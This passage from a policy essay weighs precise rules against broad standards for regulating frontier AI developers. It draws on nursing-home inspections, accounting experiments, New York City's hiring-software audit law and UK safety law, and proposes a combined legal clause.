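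*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett and colleagues, 2024) applies the debate to frontier AI and separates the question of how specific a requirement should be from the question of who should specify it. After examining nine safety practices, including red-teaming and security controls, Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start with high-level principles, have regulators closely oversee how developers apply them, and quickly build the regulators' expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. This advice depends on the assumptions that the risks are changing fast and poorly understood, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

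Events since 2024 support the assumption about fast change. For example, a law that had named the UK's Zero Energy network as its pass mark would already need a new pass mark. The assumption about developers looks weaker, because Google DeepMind became less specific as it gained experience, moving from "2x" to "substantially".

Lawmakers have also followed only part of the advice to combine flexibility with close oversight. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds but does not create a regulator that routinely inspects how they apply them.

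### Thirty-one standards and five hundred rules

A rule saves money only if inspectors can apply it cheaply and correctly. Research on nursing homes suggests that inspectors may stop doing so when they have too many rules to check.

In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, which required, for example, a "homelike environment" and staff who respected residents' dignity. The Braithwaites expected inspectors to apply such wording inconsistently, and were embarrassed to describe it to American regulators. By 1986 the United States had more than 500 federal requirements, and most American inspectors also enforced state rules that brought the total above a thousand.

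The Australian study planned to sample 50 homes in two states, and only one refused to take part. An experienced nurse visited each home at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team separately rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. They agreed on "homelike environment" in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. American researchers had earlier sent two teams to the same homes and compared the deficiencies (violations) each team reported.

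| Place | Homes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two Australian states | 50 planned | Correlation of 0.93 between the nurse's and the team's total scores, where 1 is perfect |
| Wisconsin | 20 | Both teams reported 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Both teams reported 58% of the deficiencies |

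The table exaggerates the gap because the Australian and American figures measure different things. The American figures leave out every rule that both teams thought the home had followed. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and each reports 20 violations, with five in common. The teams agree on only five of the 35 violations that either reported, or 14%, but they agree on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%.

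Timing matters too. In Wisconsin the second team came about a month after the first, so conditions in the home could have changed. In New York and Massachusetts both teams visited at the same time, as in Australia, and agreed much more often.

The Australian result is still impressive. Homes in the study met an average of only 18 of the 31 standards, so the assessors could not have agreed so often just by passing every home on every standard.

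The Braithwaites also watched 103 inspections in the two countries, and what they saw helps explain the difference. American inspectors could not keep hundreds of rules in mind, so they forgot some and used others repeatedly. Often they noticed a problem first and then searched for a rule to cite, so the number of violations they cited depended partly on how hard they looked. When they finished, the team leader ticked "met" for all the remaining rules without reading them. One team passed a home on every dietary rule because its food problems were too serious to investigate in the time available. A dietician returned two weeks later and failed the home on many of those rules.

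Australian teams discussed each of the 31 standards and listed good and bad points before rating it. If they lacked evidence on one, they had to go back for more. They also had to explain their ratings to the home's managers, who could correct mistakes.

Detailed instructions about evidence caused further trouble. In a New York study, an inspector watched staff treat a pressure sore and found inadequate care that the patient's chart did not show. Evaluators recorded this as an error because the instructions called only for checking the chart. Managers told the researchers that they could produce whatever paperwork the instructions called for. A later book, *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), calls this behavior ritualism, which means accepting the procedures of regulation while losing sight of their purpose. One home that had to write goals into its residents'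 care plans chose goals such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week."

The Braithwaites accept that their hypothesis may be wrong, because all the studies they compared were small and had design flaws. The Australian figures show agreement within each state, but the researchers suspected serious inconsistency between states. Inspectors can also agree and be wrong, just as a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long gives the same false reading every time. American inspectors who watched staff hand out medicines often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that the initial Australian visits missed.

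Other conditions in Australia would be hard to reproduce for AI. The inspectors worked for the government, and about 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. Inspectors could also ask residents whether they liked the food, but an AI auditor cannot interview victims of a disaster that has not happened. Broad wording alone does not produce consistent judgments. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act also worked with broad wording, and they often accepted whatever definition the platform supplied.

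The Australian teams' methods are easier to copy. Auditors of the full clause could be required to record the evidence for every pass as well as every failure. That requirement limits how many duties a drafter can include. Australian inspectors at first wrote a justification for each of the 31 ratings, and the reports often exceeded 50 pages, so from 1990 they grouped the justifications under seven objectives. The 17 rules would produce several dozen checklist entries, which is probably manageable, but a framework with 500 entries would tempt auditors to take the same shortcuts as American inspectors. Auditors also need permission to follow leads that no entry mentions.

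### When the rule is strict, people reinterpret the evidence

Precision can fail even with a single rule, as Andrew Cuccia, Karl Hackenbrack and Mark Nelson showed in an experiment published in *The Accounting Review* in 1995. They asked tax practitioners whether to recommend a position that favored the client but might not survive a challenge by the tax authorities. Some worked under a loosely worded standard for how strong the position had to be, and others under a stricter one that set a numerical probability.

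Practitioners with a reason to please the client interpreted the loosely worded standard generously. A numerical threshold prevented this, so they instead judged the evidence more generously and concluded that the position was strong enough to meet the threshold. The stricter standard therefore did little to reduce aggressive recommendations.

An AI developer could meet a requirement to keep the attack success rate below 1% by changing which attacks count as successes. If 12 of 1,000 attacks appear to work, the rate is 1.2%, but the developer could decide that three of the answers were too vague to help an attacker and report 0.9%. A drafter who adds a number also has to settle who scores the evidence. The full clause therefore requires the outside reviewer to approve the definition of a success and rescore every attempt.

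Precise wording can also make aggressive choices easier to defend. Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis tested this in two experiments on lease accounting, published in 2011. A company that leases a machine for most of its working life is in much the same position as one that bought it with a loan. American accounting rules at the time required the company to record the debt if the lease covered at least 75% of the machine's life. A lease covering 74% could stay off the balance sheet if it met none of the rules' other tests for recording the debt.

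Experienced financial executives who applied a less precise standard were less likely to choose the treatment that made the company look better. The strength of the audit committee (the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts) affected executives under the precise standard but made little difference to those under the less precise one. An executive who stayed under the precise standard's 75% limit could point to the rule, and the results suggested that executives with the less precise standard worried more about somebody challenging their judgment later.

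These findings seem to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which auditors used a vague standard to approve what their client wanted. But those auditors became stricter when the client posed a greater risk to them. Vague wording seems to restrain people who expect an outsider to challenge their interpretation, and otherwise to make it easier for them to justify what they already want to do. Few AI companies currently have much reason to expect such a challenge. However, the experiments used hypothetical decisions about taxes and accounts, and nobody appears to have run a similar one with the staff who decide whether an AI model is safe to release.

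### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires an exact measurement of bias in certain software that employers use to hire or promote people. Each year, an independent auditor must test the software for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

The main measurement is the impact ratio:

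> impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.2 complies as long as it publishes the figure. Other laws may still forbid the discrimination.

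The law's trigger is also quite precise. It covers the use of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer is covered if it gives the software's score a weight of 40% and interviews and experience 30% each. If it lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35%, it is no longer covered, provided the score never overrules other conclusions. The software may be identical in both cases, and nobody outside the company can see the weights.

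In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers during the law's first months. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also have used no such software, decided that their software fell outside the definition, emailed the notices, or posted the audit where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law does not cover.

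Employers also have a reason to avoid finding out whether their software is biased. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while an audit that reveals bias could expose the employer to a much more expensive discrimination case. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Groves and colleagues, who found that industry lobbying had influenced the definition of covered software.

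Gerchick and colleagues then examined the audits that employers, software vendors and auditors did publish. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Although the auditors had a formula for the ratio, they calculated it differently because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The denominator should come from the most selected group, so the ratio should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a higher one.

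The input data caused larger problems. An auditor may use "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit whose data covers few or none of its own applicants.

83% of the audits also lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all these applicants belonged to one group. In the example above, suppose another 50 people apply without stating their sex, and all of them are women. If the software rejects all 50, it has advanced 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If it advances all 50, the ratio rises to 1.2, making women the most selected group. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. If the applicants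 with missing data resembled the others, the share was 28%.

For software that scores candidates instead of selecting them, the city chose a measure that can miss bias completely. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates, then compares the shares. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, point out that employers may use a different cutoff. In one of their invented examples, two groups both have an average score of 50, but their standard deviations are 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio of the shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only people who score above 60, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second qualify, and the ratio is 0.2.

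Filippi and colleagues also tested ten scoring models from a recruitment company on data from more than 77,000 candidates. They looked at sex and ethnicity separately for each model, and in three of the 20 comparisons, the company's real cutoff produced a ratio below 0.8 but the median did not. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells such audits, but anyone can check the arithmetic in the invented examples. A better rule would have been just as precise: "The auditor shall calculate the impact ratio at the cutoff the employer uses." The mistake was choosing the wrong number, and drafters who write exact rules have more chances to make it.

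The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

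That gap suggests that an exact metric may not make reviewers agree, but it isn't a fair test of the wording, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, conducts these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations also included matters besides the metric, such as the auditor's independence. They also report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

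That may change under new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions a priority. More inspectors would help with missing audits, but they would still need to examine each company's internal hiring process to learn how much weight it gives the software. The city could make their work easier by requiring every employer that scores applicants with software to post either an audit or a signed explanation of why the law does not apply.

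### Designs that combine rules and standards

A drafter can set a broad duty and add specific minimums. New York City, for example, could have required employers to make sure that their software does not unfairly disadvantage any group and, as a minimum, to publish the impact ratio at the real cutoff. An employer that published a good ratio but used software with an obvious bias against disabled applicants would meet the minimum but still breach the duty.

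John Braithwaite proposed a stronger version in a 2002 article on legal certainty. He argued that complex, fast-changing fields should have binding principles supported by non-binding rules. If following a rule would defeat the principle, the principle prevails. A company could then no longer defend a harmful choice by saying it had followed a rule.

The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. The lease experiments suggest that a broad standard can restrain people who would otherwise exploit a threshold. The FTC's orders since 2019 add specific measures to a general program, but the encouraging evidence for them comes only from Facebook. Companies may also treat the minimum as the whole duty, as the nursing home did with its care plans.

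A law can also set a broad duty and presume that a company complies if it follows a detailed technical document. The EU's AI Act does this with harmonized standards. The company gains certainty about how to comply, and experts can update the document without waiting for a legislature.

The Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people in June 2017, shows how detailed guidance can fail. England's building regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Government guidance explained how to comply, and a builder who followed it could use that as evidence of compliance. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found serious faults in the guidance and criticized the industry for treating it as a full statement of the law. In a government-commissioned test in 2001, panels of the type later used on the tower had burned violently, but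 the government did not tighten its guidance. Following outdated guidance should therefore not excuse a company that ignores a danger it knows about.

A drafter can also place the burden of proof on the company. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". If a prosecutor shows that an employer exposed workers to a risk, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so the employer bears the risk created by the vague wording. English courts have held since 1949 that an employer may decline a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

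Deaths of employees at work in Great Britain fell by more than 80% in the four decades after the act. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the act worked, because many jobs moved from mines and factories to offices in the same period. Juries and judges also had long experience of ladders and machinery, but nobody has comparable experience of AI models. The burden of proof would matter most where evidence is missing, as it was for GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy.

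Finally, a drafter can schedule revisions. An annual review would help keep thresholds current, but the American nursing home rules show that revision can make things worse. Reforms in 1986 cut the federal requirements from more than 500 to 357, and a law passed the next year added many new ones, each answering a reasonable complaint about vagueness. Reviewers should therefore have to consider deleting rules as well as adding them. The drafter should also specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Keeping the old rules in force, with the broad duty behind them, is safer than letting them lapse, which would reward companies for delaying the review.

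The four designs fit together. Added to the full clause, they might read:

> The developer must reduce the risk of severe harm from each model so far as is reasonably practicable, and be able to prove that it has. Following the current version of rules 1 to 17 is sufficient proof, except for a danger that the developer knew about or would have discovered with reasonable care. The developer may replace a rule only if it first proves to the regulator that its alternative would control the risk at least as well. Each year, the regulator must publish its reasons for keeping, changing or deleting each rule. A rule remains in force until the regulator changes or deletes it.

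"Reasonable care" is as vague as "adequate", but here a regulator or court would interpret it, and the developer would have to persuade them that it had taken such care. Without this requirement, a developer could keep its protection by not looking for dangers outside the 17 rules, much as an employer in New York can avoid a damaging audit by never commissioning one.
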